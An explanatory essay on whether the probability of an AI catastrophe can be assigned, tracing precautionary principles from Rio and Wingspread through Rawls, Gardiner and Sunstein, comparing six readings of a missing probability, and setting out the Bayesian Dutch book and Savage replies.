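# Whether the Probability of AI Catastrophe Can Be Assigned, and What That Means for Precaution

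## Precautionary principles that apply only when probabilities are missing

A precautionary principle is a rule for acting against a possible harm before anyone has proved that it will happen. Such rules entered international law in the 1980s, mainly for pollution and public health, after officials had several times waited too long for proof. For example, regulators disregarded the danger of asbestos until scientists had established its link to lung disease, and by then it was too late to prevent much of the damage.

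The most quoted version of the precautionary principle comes from the 1992 United Nations conference in Rio de Janeiro, where governments agreed that "lack of full scientific certainty" is no reason to put off cost-effective measures when serious or irreversible damage threatens. At the Wingspread conference in 1998, around 35 scientists, lawyers, policymakers and environmentalists went further, saying that people should take precautions even when science has not fully established cause and effect, and that whoever proposes the activity bears the burden of proof. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* notes that the Rio wording only removes an excuse for inaction, while the Wingspread wording calls for action.

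The more strongly the precautionary principle is worded, the more exposed it is to the objection that precautions carry risks too. A ban on genetically modified crops eliminates whatever danger the crops pose, but it may also deprive poor people of cheap food. A stay-at-home order prevents some of the worst outcomes of a pandemic, but it does harm for as long as it lasts. Anyone who applied the strong rule consistently would have to forbid both the activity and the ban on it. The American legal scholar Cass Sunstein had been one of the sharpest critics on this point, but in *Reconstructing the Precautionary Principle* (2005) he accepted that taking precautions makes sense and tried to reformulate the principle more narrowly, to cover chiefly catastrophic risks and irreversible harms.

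Some of the narrower rules apply only to catastrophic or irreversible harm, and only when nobody can put a probability on it. In this section, a rule with both restrictions is called a narrowed precautionary principle, and the second restriction is called its trigger condition. The first restriction keeps the rule from applying to everyday dangers. The second looks odd, because not knowing how likely a disaster is would seem to make it harder to decide what to do, yet the rule applies only in that case. The reason for this restriction comes from decision theory, the study of how to choose well when the results of a choice are uncertain.

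### Risk, uncertainty and maximin

In decision theory, a person faces "risk" when they know both the possible outcomes and the probability of each, as a roulette player does. The standard advice for such cases is to choose the option with the highest expected value, which is calculated by multiplying the value of each possible outcome by its probability and adding the results.

The economist Frank Knight argued in 1921 that in many situations the chooser can list the outcomes but cannot assign probabilities to them, a condition now called Knightian uncertainty. If the chooser knows only a range for the probability, the uncertainty is bounded. John Maynard Keynes drew the same distinction, counting the prospect of a European war and the price of copper twenty years ahead as uncertain, but not roulette. Ignorance is worse, because some of the possible outcomes are themselves unknown. People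 can name and describe human extinction caused by AI, so if its probability is missing, the case is one of Knightian uncertainty in that respect, even if AI may also bring unforeseen outcomes.

A credence, also called a subjective probability, is a person's degree of belief expressed as a number from 0 to 1. People can have credences about events that have never happened and have no recorded frequency. Much of the dispute over the trigger condition is about whether having a credence counts as being able to assign a probability.

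Nobody can calculate an expected value without probabilities, so a decision-maker needs another rule. Under maximin, the best-known candidate, the decision-maker chooses the option whose worst outcome is least bad. They only need to rank the outcomes from better to worse, without measuring how much better or worse each one is.

As a general rule for choosing, though, maximin does badly. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a small example with two options and two scenarios. The first option yields 7 in one scenario and 6 in the other; the second yields 15 and 5. Someone who follows maximin takes the first option, because its worst outcome, 6, is better than the second's, 5. If the second scenario has probability *p*, the expected values are 7 − *p* for the first option and 15 − 10*p* for the second, so the second is better whenever *p* is below 8/9, or about 89%. At a *p* of 1%,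 the expected values are 6.99 and 14.9, and it would be absurd to give up the larger one for a slightly better worst case.

That verdict depends on knowing *p*. Maximin is much more appealing in an example from the philosopher Stephen Gardiner. Under option A, a person either receives $100 or is shot. Under option B, the person receives either $50 or a slap on the wrist. Nothing more is known. Being shot is far worse than a slap on the wrist, so maximin favours B, and most people would presumably choose it too.

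Known probabilities could reverse the choice. Suppose that A has a 99.99999% chance of paying the $100 and a one in ten million chance of ending in being shot, while B has a 99.99999% chance of ending in the slap. Even if the slap counted as no loss, being shot would have to count as a loss of about a billion dollars for B to have the higher expected value. If the chance of being shot were one in a hundred, hardly anyone would choose A, though the possible outcomes would be the same. Someone who knows the probabilities but considers only the worst case ignores information that should decide the choice, which is why a principle built on maximin needs the trigger condition.

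### Rawls's conditions and Gardiner's principle

The trigger condition came into the debate on precaution from political philosophy. In *A Theory of Justice* (1971) John Rawls imagined people choosing the basic principles of their society without knowing what place in it they would occupy. Rawls held that they should use maximin, and so should prefer principles under which even the worst-off position is tolerable. He knew that maximin is usually a poor guide. He defended it for situations with three features:

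1. The choosers cannot assign probabilities to the outcomes, or are at best extremely unsure of them.
2. They care "very little, if anything," for what they might gain above the minimum that maximin secures for them.
3. The options they would be rejecting have outcomes that "one can hardly accept".

Rawls thought the case for maximin was clearest when all three features were present to the highest degree. He did not claim that the rule applied generally outside such cases.

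Richard Musgrave and other economists objected in the 1970s that only people with an infinite aversion to risk would choose by maximin, since it rejects every gamble with a lower worst outcome, however good the odds. The reply is that under Knightian uncertainty the chooser doesn't know the odds. Someone who refuses a large gain because of a danger known to be one in a million is very timid, but the same refusal doesn't show the same timidity when the person can't tell whether the danger is one in a million or one in two. This reply works only while the uncertainty is wide. If the chooser knows that the probability of disaster is between 0.02% and 0.05%, the economists' objection mostly holds.

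Gardiner applied Rawls's conditions to environmental policy in *A core precautionary principle* (2006). Under his Rawlsian Core Precautionary Principle, decision-makers should take precautions against the worst case when Rawls's three conditions hold and the outcomes considered are realistic. When probabilities are missing, in his words, the chooser has "no reliable information about how likely the disaster was to occur". He used buying insurance as an illustration, and his main application was climate change. He took the first condition to hold there because the complexity of the climate system leaves the size, distribution and timing of the costs uncertain. He also thought a reasonable case could be made for applying the principle to genetically modified crops, though that example is less convincing now.

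According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Gardiner thinks disputes over climate precautions are mostly about whether the principle's conditions are met, and much less about whether the principle is sound. This fairly describes disputes over AI too, but it means that the case for precaution depends heavily on showing that the conditions are met. In *The Argument from Catastrophe in Climate Change*, Steigleder, Graf Keyserlingk and Richter (2024) point to a difference between Rawls's case and any real one. Rawls was designing a thought experiment, so he could stipulate that the probabilities were missing. When a government makes decisions about energy or technology, somebody has to show that they are.

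The second condition is also demanding, and it can make the principle seem trivial. A society that can remove a possible catastrophe while giving up almost nothing needs no special principle to justify doing so. Without the condition, however, the principle can have ruinous results. A country might face twenty hazards that could be catastrophic and have no known probability, and twenty more that are very bad but not catastrophic, some of them 90% likely. If each hazard is expensive to remove and the country follows maximin, it will spend its money on the first group and may have nothing left for harms that are nearly certain. Steigleder and colleagues think climate policy does not meet the condition, because the measures that would avert catastrophe have heavy costs, and perhaps catastrophic risks, of their own. For AI, the comparable loss would be the medical, scientific and economic gains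 that a society forgoes by holding back.

### Sunstein's versions

Sunstein proposed a similar rule for regulators. His Anti-Catastrophe Principle concerns "catastrophic risks to which probabilities cannot be assigned". For such risks, regulators "might well do best to follow maximin", which means identifying the worst-case scenarios and choosing the approach that eliminates the worst of them. His example in 2005 was global warming. He argued that if aggressive measures against it were justified, one reason was that existing science did not allow anyone to assign probabilities to the worst cases.

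A year later, Sunstein (2006), in *Irreversible and Catastrophic*, set out two principles. His short statement of one of them, the Catastrophic Harm Precautionary Principle, treats the mere possibility of a catastrophe as reason enough for "special precautions against the worst-case scenarios". The statement doesn't mention probabilities, so read alone it would cover a catastrophe with a known probability of 2% as well as one whose probability can't be assigned. Only the version that uses maximin to justify the precautions, as in 2005, requires the probability to be missing, so anyone who invokes "Sunstein's principle" against AI needs to say which version they mean.

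The Irreversible Harm Precautionary Principle applies when a harm cannot be undone and regulators "lack information about its magnitude and likelihood". It recommends a milder response than the principle for catastrophic harms. Sunstein borrows the idea of an option from finance, where a buyer pays a modest sum now for the right to act later. Regulators who follow the principle give something up today to keep the ability to prevent the harm once they know more. A government might, for instance, leave a wetland undeveloped for ten years while biologists study it. The harm need not be catastrophic, and the reasoning does not rely on the worst case. It depends on the prospect of learning something useful in the meantime, so it gives little help where the knowledge would arrive too late to act on. Extinction would be both irreversible and catastrophic, so either principle could in theory apply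 to AI, but the irreversible harm principle would support buying time, while the catastrophic harm principle would support ruling out the worst outcome.

The difference in wording between Gardiner and Sunstein affects which cases a precautionary principle covers. Sunstein refers to catastrophes "to which probabilities cannot be assigned", and a strict reader could say that a catastrophe no longer qualifies once a competent person assigns it a probability. Gardiner's phrase, "no reliable information", also covers cases where probabilities have been assigned but don't deserve trust. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy defines uncertainty more loosely still, including cases where people have only partial or imprecise information about probabilities. The loosest wording would cover very many policy problems, and the strictest perhaps almost none.

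### The argument applied to AI

In 2024 Sunstein applied his 2005 argument about global warming to artificial intelligence. If aggressive measures against AI are justified, he argued, one reason is that the dangers are potentially catastrophic and no one can assign probabilities to the worst cases with present knowledge. He deliberately kept this claim conditional. He thinks pure Knightian uncertainty is fairly rare in regulation, and he warns that eliminating the worst cases of AI would also mean losing extraordinary gains in money, health and safety. But he thinks such uncertainty may arise with AI, and he concludes that strong protective measures are reasonable where a catastrophe has an unknown probability and waiting to learn more would be imprudent.

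A second application comes from international law. In *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025) argue that states have a legal duty to regulate AI because it might cause human extinction. They treat precaution as a general principle of international law and apply it through the human right to life. They sort dangers into three groups: those scientists agree exist, those scientists accept as possible but whose likelihood is unclear, and those whose existence scientists dispute. They put human extinction from AI in the last group and argue that waiting for proof could be fatal. The spokesman for small island states gave a similar warning, "The proof, we fear, will kill us," during the climate negotiations of 1991.

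This argument differs from Sunstein's, although both are called precautionary. Druzin and colleagues rely on the Rio wording, under which precaution can apply without full scientific certainty. A danger can have a well-founded probability, such as 10%, and still be uncertain in that sense, so citing survey respondents who put the odds of an AI catastrophe at 10% or more does not weaken their case. The same figure is a problem for anyone who relies on a principle limited to cases where probabilities are missing, because it seems to supply one. Lawyers still disagree about whether the Rio principle obliges states to act or merely permits them to, and about how far it applies beyond the environment, but neither dispute depends on whether a probability can be found.

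Applied to AI, the argument from a narrowed precautionary principle has four steps:

1. A catastrophe caused by AI is a credible threat.
2. No probability can be assigned to that catastrophe.
3. The other conditions of the principle hold, including the condition that precaution costs relatively little of what people care about.
4. Therefore precaution is required.

What follows is about the second premise, the trigger condition. A sceptic can attack it by arguing that a rational person always has a credence to work with, or by pointing to the estimates of AI extinction risk that researchers have already published.

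If the probability of AI catastrophe can be assigned, ordinary expected value can still justify strong precautions. Someone who puts the chance of extinction at 5%, for example, can multiply it by the size of the loss. But the dispute is then about the number, and an opponent who can argue it down from 5% to one in a million weakens the case a great deal. If no probability can be assigned, the opponent has to show instead that the threat is not credible or that precaution is too burdensome.

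## What it can mean that a probability cannot be assigned

In 2024 Sunstein asked how likely AI is to cause horrific harm within the next 50 years. He offered 10%, 20%, 40% and 60% as candidates and doubted that anyone had a basis for choosing among them. "No probability can be assigned" can mean this, but it can also mean that there are no numbers to offer, or several other things. Some of these claims are easy to show for AI and some are very hard, so someone arguing for precaution can prove an easy one and then rely on a hard one.

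### Six readings

The literature on precaution and the official guidance contain at least six readings of the trigger condition:

- (a) Nobody can name a number. No competent person, when asked, is able to state a probability for the catastrophe.
- (b) No frequency or tested theory yields a number. There is no record of similar cases to count, and no theory that has passed tests elsewhere from which someone could calculate the probability.
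- (c) The evidence does not single out one number. Two people could have the same evidence, reason without error and still arrive at different probabilities.
- (d) No available number is reliable enough to justify public action. People have produced numbers, but a government should not base a decision of this kind on any of them.
- (e) The evidence supports only a wide range. It rules out some probabilities, but the ones that remain are far apart.
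- (f) The parties to the decision cannot agree on a number. Each of them may have one, and they still disagree after hearing each other's reasons.

Knight and Keynes had something like (b) in mind. Keynes wrote that for some matters there is "no scientific basis on which to form any calculable probability whatever". Gardiner's phrase about having no reliable information is closer to (d). Rawls is also closer to (d) when he says that maximin is appropriate where it is reasonable to discount "conjectural estimates of likelihoods", because this assumes that such estimates exist.

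Five cases help to separate the readings. The first is an ordinary coin toss. The second is the impact, within the next century, of an asteroid as large as the one that killed the dinosaurs. The third is Sunstein's urn, which holds 250 balls, some blue and some green, in a proportion he refuses to disclose. A player who draws a blue ball wins $1,000, and one who draws a green ball pays him $1,000. The fourth is a question the social theorist Jon Elster asked in 1983, whether Norway will be a democracy or a dictatorship in the year 3000. The fifth is an AI catastrophe within 50 years. In the table, "yes" means that no probability can be assigned to the case in that reading's sense.

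| Reading | Coin | Asteroid | Urn | Norway in 3000 | AI catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (a) Nobody can name a number | no | no | no | no | no |
| (b) No frequency or tested theory yields one | no | no | yes | yes | plausibly |
| (c) The evidence does not single one out | no | no | disputed | probably | disputed |
| (d) None is reliable enough for public action | no | no | yes | yes | disputed |
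| (e) The evidence supports only a wide range | no | no | yes | yes | disputed |
| (f) The parties cannot agree on one | no | no | depends who plays | probably | disputed |

The table includes the asteroid because people arguing about AI often go from "this has never happened" to "nobody can say how likely it is". No human has seen an impact of that size, but astronomers can estimate its probability from the ages of craters, telescope counts of asteroids and the laws of motion. Such impacts happen roughly once in a hundred million years, so the chance is about one in a million per century. A catastrophe can therefore be unprecedented in human history even though none of the six readings applies to it.

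It is hard to think of a case that meets reading (a). Elster granted that one could get a political scientist to state a probability for Norway. Bayesians go further and argue that anyone's willingness to bet reveals such a number. If the trigger condition meant (a), a narrowed precautionary principle would never apply. Pointing out that people can always name a number refutes only this reading, which no careful defender of the principle holds.

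### The urn and Norway

Even the urn, the purest of the five cases, is disputed. Someone who knows nothing about the mixture might say 50%, because they have no reason to expect one colour more than the other. This applies the Principle of Insufficient Reason, under which people without information should treat the possibilities as equally likely. Sunstein calls it arbitrary, because lacking a reason to think the colours unequal doesn't give anyone a reason to think them equal. In his version of the game there is even a reason to expect green, because he filled the urn, won't reveal the proportion and collects $1,000 on every green ball. He also describes a variant in which a computer sets the proportion using a program written by a stranger. That removes the motive to cheat, but it makes 50% only slightly more defensible, because nobody knows what the stranger wanted.

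Two people who both put a probability at 50% may still respond differently to the same evidence. Suppose one thinks all 251 possible mixtures, from no blue balls to 250, are equally likely, while the other thinks somebody coloured each ball by tossing a coin. Both give a 50% chance of blue on the first draw. The ball comes out blue and goes back into the urn. The first person should now put the chance of blue on the next draw at about 67%, and the second should put it at 50.2%. With an ordinary coin, one more toss would hardly change anyone's estimate, because the 50% is based on a great many earlier tosses.

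The table treats agreement separately from evidence because either can exist without the other. Two players might agree on 50% for the urn with no evidence to support it, in which case reading (f) is not met but reading (b) is. A gambler may also insist that a coin is due to come up heads, but his disagreement does not change the probability.

Elster granted that the political scientist would produce a number for Norway, but asked whether anyone would "even contemplate acting on the basis of this numerical magnitude". This is reading (d), and it seems right for Norway, because the event is nearly a thousand years away and nobody has ever checked a political forecast over such a period. But Norway is an easy case, because nobody has to do anything now about its constitution in the year 3000. When a decision is pressing, refusing to use any number also has consequences, and a poor estimate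 may be better than none.

### AI catastrophe under the six readings

AI catastrophe plainly fails reading (a). Researchers have been naming numbers for years, including those whom Druzin and colleagues cite.

It plausibly meets reading (b). According to Sunstein, an event may have no assignable probability if it is new or unrepeatable, if it comes from a system whose parts interact in unforeseeable ways, or if it depends on too many factors to list beforehand. All three conditions seem to apply to AI. There is no set of civilisations that built machines more capable than themselves, so nobody can count how many survived. People sometimes count something else instead. The record of past inventions is reassuring, since none of them wiped out humanity, but the record of what happened to other species once humans arrived is much less so. No rule settles which record to use. There is also no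 tested theory from which to calculate the probability of extinction. Researchers can measure how often present models misbehave in experiments, but they have no tested way to get from those rates to that probability. A defender of the published estimates could reply that such measurements are a good enough basis for a number, which is why the table entry is "plausibly".

Whether AI meets (c) depends on a dispute about rationality in general. Someone who denies that the evidence singles out one number can point to two well-informed researchers, one who puts the probability of catastrophe at 10% and another who puts it at 0.1%, and ask which has made a mistake. Someone who thinks evidence always favours one number will answer that at least one of them has, even if nobody can yet identify the mistake.

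Reading (d) cannot be settled for AI in general, because the answer depends on the action being considered, so anyone who uses it has to specify the action. Suppose that compulsory safety inspections are worth their cost if the probability of catastrophe is above 0.1%, and that a ten-year moratorium is worth its cost only above 5%. Suppose also that the best available estimate is 5% but could be wrong by a factor of ten either way, so the true probability may be anywhere from 0.5% to 50%. That estimate is reliable enough to justify the inspections, since even the lowest figure is above 0.1%, but it doesn't settle whether the moratorium is justified. The trigger condition, under reading (d), is therefore met for the moratorium but not for the inspections.

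For (e), the dispute is about where the range begins and ends. Druzin and colleagues report general agreement that the risk is "non-zero", but that lower limit excludes almost nothing. Other people would defend much tighter limits, and the published estimates are directly relevant to whether those limits can be defended.

Disagreement about the probability is easy to see, but reading (f) requires more than that. Druzin and colleagues observe that there is no scientific consensus on the exact probability. But the parties to a decision about AI include governments, companies and the public as well as scientists, and people who have not agreed so far may still be able to. Whether persistent expert disagreement would be enough by itself is a separate question.

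Reading (b) is the easiest to establish for AI, but on its own it is a weak basis for maximin. A forecaster who gives a candidate a 70% chance of winning has no frequency for that election, which will happen only once. But if the forecaster's 70% predictions have come true about 70% of the time, a voter would be foolish to ignore the figure and consider only the worst result. The case for maximin assumed that the chooser had nothing that ought to decide the matter, so (b) supports maximin only if the available numbers are also unreliable, as in (d), or cover too wide a range, as in (e). Whether (d) or (e) holds for AI is disputed.

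### Pure and bounded uncertainty

Unlike the other readings, reading (e) is a matter of degree. Sunstein describes a continuum from risk to what he calls pure Knightian uncertainty, with narrowly bounded uncertainty next to risk. An official who knows only that each of 10 million people faces a chance of harm between one in 40,000 and one in 20,000 can still expect between 250 and 500 people to come to harm, which is enough for most purposes. The uncertainty hardly matters if the limits on the probability are 1.99% and 2%, but if they are 1% and 99%, the official is close to pure Knightian uncertainty.

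His example near the pure end is whether at least a hundred million people will be alive in 10,000 years. He is willing to say little more than that the probability is above 0% and below 100%.

Sunstein thinks the pure kind is rare because regulators have ways to avoid it. They can often count past cases. Where they can't, they may be able to give a range, such as a 2% to 30% probability of a catastrophic pandemic. They can also try assigning probabilities to the probabilities. An official who thinks the chance of disaster is equally likely to be 1% or 21% can average the two and use 11%.

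If the official had no grounds for weighting the two figures equally, there are no better grounds for the 11% average. The law professor Daniel Farber (2022), in *Catastrophic Uncertainty and Regulatory Impact Analysis*, makes this complaint about a formal model in which the decision-maker gives a numerical weight to each candidate distribution. The model suits cases where people know all the candidates and are unsure only which is correct, because they can't weight distributions they haven't identified.

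The claim about rarity seems right for regulation as a whole, since most of what regulators deal with, such as car crashes and food poisoning, happens often. But it gives little guidance on AI, because a new technology with no comparable record is where one would look for exceptions. Sunstein concedes that exotic cases arise and that "we are living with some of them". His argument does establish that pure uncertainty should not be the default assumption. Someone who says that the probability of AI catastrophe could be anything should be ready to explain why, for example, 99% within a year should not be ruled out.

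### Whether a trigger can come in degrees

Maximin is supposed to apply when the trigger is on and expected value when it is off, but the width of a probability range varies continuously. If a range from 1% to 99% turns the trigger on and a range from 1.99% to 2% doesn't, somebody has to choose a cutoff between those widths, and almost any choice will look arbitrary.

A vague rule can still work. Courts can apply the standard of proof beyond reasonable doubt without attaching a percentage to it because many cases are clear. The more serious problem is that the width of a range may be the wrong thing to measure. A range from 0.0001% to 1% is less than one percentage point wide, but its upper end is ten thousand times its lower end. For small probabilities of very large losses, the ratio usually matters more than the width, because the expected loss is also ten thousand times as large at the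 upper end.

The decision also depends on where the range lies. Call the probability at which proceeding and holding back have equal expected value the break-even probability, and suppose it is 1% for some AI project. If the range is 10% to 90%, holding back has the higher expected value at every probability in it, so the chooser doesn't need maximin even though the range is extremely wide. A range of 0.5% to 2% is narrow but includes the break-even probability, so it leaves the decision open. A trigger based on width alone would therefore apply maximin in the first case, where it isn't needed, but not in the second, where it might be. A better trigger would be whether the range extends to both sides of the break-even probability, but this would depend on what is lost by taking precautions, which the narrowed principle was meant to treat as a separate condition.

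If a precautionary rule is triggered by the limits of a range of probabilities, somebody has to determine those limits. *How to Navigate Uncertainty About AI Consciousness* (2026) describes a similar problem for rules that would protect an AI system once its probability of being sentient passes a threshold. If nobody can confidently place the system above or below the threshold, the uncertainty that was meant to trigger the rule also keeps anyone from applying it with confidence. A trigger based on a range has the same weakness, because people who can't agree on a probability for AI catastrophe are unlikely to agree on the highest and lowest defensible ones.

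One option is to vary the response with the uncertainty. Farber finds several versions of the Catastrophic Harm Precautionary Principle in Sunstein's work. Under the mildest, regulators only have to consider catastrophic risks, including very unlikely ones. A stricter version adds a margin of safety, whose size depends on what it costs, much as a household decides how much insurance to buy. The strictest is the maximin version. A government could use the mild version when its range of probabilities is fairly narrow and move towards the strictest as the range widens.

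This works, but it makes the narrowed principle less attractive to advocates of strong measures. With an on-off trigger, showing that the probability is missing is enough to justify ruling out the worst outcome. With a sliding scale, it justifies only some extra caution, and how much is again open to dispute. *There is no core to precaution* goes further and rejects Gardiner's whole project. It argues that no single decision rule captures precaution, because precaution consists of many different practices suited to different stages of dealing with a dilemma. If that is correct, looking for a single trigger is a mistake. But this wouldn't help anyone who rests a case about AI on Gardiner's or Sunstein's rule, since those rules do have a trigger.

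### What official guidance requires

Regulators have described missing probabilities for decades, in wordings that fit different readings. The European Commission's *Communication from the Commission on the precautionary principle* (2000) applies the principle once officials have identified a potentially dangerous effect and scientific evaluation does not allow them to determine the risk "with sufficient certainty". This mainly fits reading (d), because certainty can only be "sufficient" for some purpose.

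The Commission also distinguishes the precautionary principle from the caution that scientists routinely build into their assessments. A toxicologist who has tested a chemical only on animals may divide the safe dose by a safety factor before applying it to people, using a larger factor when the data are worse. This adjustment handles bounded uncertainty. The precautionary principle is for cases where such adjustments fail, because nobody can extrapolate from the data and scientists suspect a cause but haven't demonstrated it. AI catastrophe is more like these cases than like the chemical, because it has no equivalent of a measured safe dose to adjust.

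Elsewhere, the Commission notes that some experts describe uncertainty as a confidence interval around the probability, which is close to (e). It also wants officials to take account of a scientific minority if that minority is credible and reputable. It cites a ruling by the World Trade Organization's appeal body, in a dispute over growth hormones, that divergent views among qualified scientists who have studied the issue "may indicate a state of scientific uncertainty". This gives (f) a limited role, in which disagreement is a sign of uncertainty and not the whole of it.

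The communication is still not a narrowed precautionary principle. The Commission wrote that officials should not use the lack of a "quantitative evaluation of the probability" as an excuse for inaction, so a missing number only removes an objection to acting, as in the Rio wording. The possible responses range from funding research to a total ban, and officials are supposed to compare the costs and benefits of each. Failing the condition also has milder consequences than under Gardiner's principle, because regulators may control a well-measured danger just as strictly through ordinary risk management.

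Circular A-4, the White House budget office's guidance to federal agencies on weighing the costs and benefits of regulation, describes a similar condition but leads to a different conclusion. According to *Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A-4*, the office replaced the 2003 text with a revision that applied to proposed rules from March 2024, then rescinded the revision in February 2025 and reinstated the old text. The 2003 text, which Farber quotes, recognises that uncertainty may be so large that an agency can only present scenarios "without assessing the relative likelihood of each scenario quantitatively". It gives the example of a small number of studies with strongly divergent results.

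This is mostly reading (b) with some of (f), and it is weaker than either might suggest, since the agency may still report which scenario seems most likely. Someone who can rank outcomes by likelihood knows something about them, even without knowing their probabilities. For example, someone who says only that AI catastrophe is less likely than not has ranked two outcomes and so ruled out every probability of 50% or more. When uncertainty could change the result, the circular advises agencies to consider more research before they make a rule. American officials can therefore cite a lack of knowledge as a reason to wait, while European officials can cite it as a reason to act early.

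Farber thinks the circular treats the problem as an afterthought. He uses "deep uncertainty" for cases where nobody can quantify the probabilities "with reasonable confidence", and he gives runaway AI as an example because it would be unprecedented. His definition is a form of (d), and his reason for applying it to AI is a form of (b), but the asteroid shows that lack of precedent alone doesn't establish (d). He makes a better argument elsewhere, that when two models of a situation have completely different implications, this suggests that people don't understand the process they are modelling, and the truth may differ from both models. Similarly, a player who can't tell whether Sunstein's urn is mostly blue or mostly green should also wonder whether it contains balls of a third colour, or whether the bet will be paid. On this argument, conflicting models would be a reason to doubt the whole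 range of estimates, not only the choice of a number within it. The argument is strongest where the models contradict each other about how things work, and weaker where they share a mechanism and differ over one input.

The broadest definition in common use comes from Robert Lempert, Steven Popper and Steven Bankes at the RAND Corporation. They call uncertainty deep when analysts do not know, or the parties to a decision cannot agree on, any of three things: the model that connects actions to consequences, the probabilities of the model's inputs, or how much the consequences matter. Disagreement alone is sufficient, so the definition fully includes (f). It also covers disputes about values, which have nothing to do with probability. Two ministers could both put the chance of AI catastrophe at 3% and still face deep uncertainty in this sense because they disagree about how much the lives of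 future generations count.

AI catastrophe easily meets this definition, but that doesn't show that the trigger condition holds. Lempert and his colleagues were identifying situations in which planners should test their plans against many possible futures instead of looking for the single best forecast. A definition can be broad if meeting it only changes the planning method, but it needs to be stricter if meeting it means that a society must give up whatever has the worst possible outcome.

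The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) sets out how developers of the most advanced models can meet their safety obligations under the EU's AI Act. The code is voluntary, as CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, notes. Companies that sign its safety chapter recognise "the important role of the Precautionary Principle", particularly for risks where the "lack or quality of scientific data does not yet permit a complete assessment". This is a much weaker condition than having no probability, and the word "particularly" means that the principle isn't limited even to risks that meet it. The code draws only a modest consequence from the principle, which is that companies should consider where current trends in adoption and research are heading when they list a model's risks.

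Elsewhere in the code, the same companies commit to estimating the probability and severity of harm for every systemic risk they identify. They may do this in percentages or with a label such as "unlikely". They then add a safety margin for the limits of their assessment, much as the toxicologist does with a chemical. A company that declined to estimate the probability of a catastrophe, on the ground that none can be assigned, would break this commitment, so the code evidently rejects reading (a). A company can accept (b), (c) or (e) and still comply, because "unlikely" does not imply an underlying frequency, is compatible with more than one number and has no exact limits.

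## The Bayesian reply that a probability can always be assigned

Companies that sign the European code have to estimate a probability for every systemic risk they identify, even if only in words. Many economists and statisticians think that anyone who makes decisions also has to assign probabilities, at least implicitly. These Bayesians treat probabilities as degrees of belief and revise them as evidence arrives. In their view, someone can have good or bad grounds for their probability of AI catastrophe, but they can't avoid having one.

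In 1976 the economist Milton Friedman wrote of Knight's distinction between risk and uncertainty that "I do not believe it is valid", and that we may treat people "as if they assigned numerical probabilities to every conceivable event". He was following the statistician L. J. Savage, whose book *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954) contains the theorem on which the Bayesian reply mostly rests.

Applied to the trigger condition, the reply has two premises and two conclusions:

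1. A rational agent's choices fit a single set of probabilities, so that the agent acts as if it had those probabilities and maximised expected value.
2. Regulators have to choose what to do about AI, and doing nothing is one of the options.
3. Therefore a rational regulator has a probability for AI catastrophe.
4. Therefore the trigger condition is never met.

The second premise is hard to deny, since a government that puts off regulating AI has chosen to leave it unregulated for now. Most of the dispute is about the first.

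Even one choice can reveal a limit on the probability a decision-maker assigns to an event. Suppose a government turns down a $10 billion safety programme that would certainly avert a catastrophe it values at $100 trillion. If it goes by expected value, it is treating the catastrophe as less than 0.01% likely, because 0.01% of $100 trillion is $10 billion. This is only an upper limit, and the government's next decision might imply a quite different one. Bayesians rely on a betting argument and Savage's theorem to show that all of a rational agent's choices would fit a single probability.

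### Bets that lose for certain

In the 1920s, Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti independently worked out how to infer a person's credence from a bet. Pawitan and Lee (2021), in *On rereading Savage*, compare the method to sharing a cake, where one child cuts and the other chooses. One person names a price for a bet that pays $100 if some event happens, and the other then decides who buys the bet and who sells it. Someone whose credence in the event is 0.25 does best to name $25, because they might have to sell the bet for less than it is worth to them if they name a lower price, or buy it for more if they name a higher one.

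People who name prices in this way can contradict themselves. Let A be the claim that AI will cause a catastrophe this century. Suppose someone will pay $0.30 for a bet that pays $1 if A is true, and $0.80 for a bet that pays $1 if A is false. The two bets cost them $1.10. Exactly one will win, so they get $1 back and lose $0.10 whatever happens. Philosophers call a set of bets that guarantees a loss a Dutch book. If the two prices added up to only $0.90, an opponent could buy both bets from this person, who would again lose $0.10. Prices that add up to $1, such as $0.30 and $0.70, avoid both losses.

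The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* explains that anyone whose prices break the rules of probability is open to a Dutch book. A converse theorem from 1955 shows that, with some restrictions on the bets, obeying the rules is enough to avoid one. But the loss is certain only if somebody places and settles the bets. Someone whose prices break the rules may never meet a bookmaker clever enough to exploit them, or may refuse to bet. They might even make a certain gain if an opponent took the wrong side. Ramsey and de Finetti regarded prices that break the rules as a kind of inconsistency, and if that is right, it doesn't matter much whether anyone loses money.

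Even so, the argument gives little help with AI. It doesn't show which probability to assign, because someone who puts A at 30% and someone who puts it at 0.01% are equally safe from a guaranteed loss if each one's other prices are consistent with that number. It also assumes that people will name one price at which they would either buy or sell. Regulators have to choose a policy, but nobody makes them name such a price. A person who would buy the bet on A only below $0.10 and sell it only above $0.60, with matching limits for the opposite bet, gives a bookmaker no way to guarantee a profit.

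A government is not a single bettor, either. Pawitan and Lee describe an arbitrage between two people who are each consistent. If one department prices a $100 bet on some event at $25 and another prices it at $15, an outsider can buy from the second, sell to the first and keep $10 whatever happens. This gives departments that share a budget a reason to agree on a probability, but it doesn't show that they already do.

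### What Savage proved

Savage started from preferences. In his theory a person chooses among acts, and the outcome of each act depends on which state of the world is the true one. For a regulator, the acts might be to license a powerful AI system or to refuse, and the states might be that the system would cause a catastrophe or that it wouldn't. Savage assumed that the person has preferences among all possible ways of attaching outcomes to states, including many that nobody could carry out. He then laid down axioms for these preferences. Leaving aside a technical one for cases with infinitely many outcomes, they are, in plain words:

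- **Ordering:** The person can compare any two acts, preferring one or being indifferent, and their preferences don't run in a circle.
- **The sure-thing principle:** If two acts have the same outcome in some states, the person ignores those states when choosing between them.
- **State independence:** The person ranks outcomes in the same way whichever state is true.
- **Prize independence:** Which of two events the person would rather bet on doesn't depend on the size of the prize.
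- **Non-triviality:** The person is not indifferent between everything.
- **Continuity:** No outcome is so good or so bad that it outweighs everything else however small its chance.

Savage proved that if someone's preferences satisfy the axioms, there is exactly one set of probabilities, together with a scale of values, such that they always prefer the act with the higher expected value. Roughly, the probabilities come from comparing events with lottery tickets. Someone who would rather stake a prize on A than on three tickets out of a hundred, but would rather stake it on four tickets than on A, must give A a probability between 3% and 4%. A lottery with more tickets would narrow this range.

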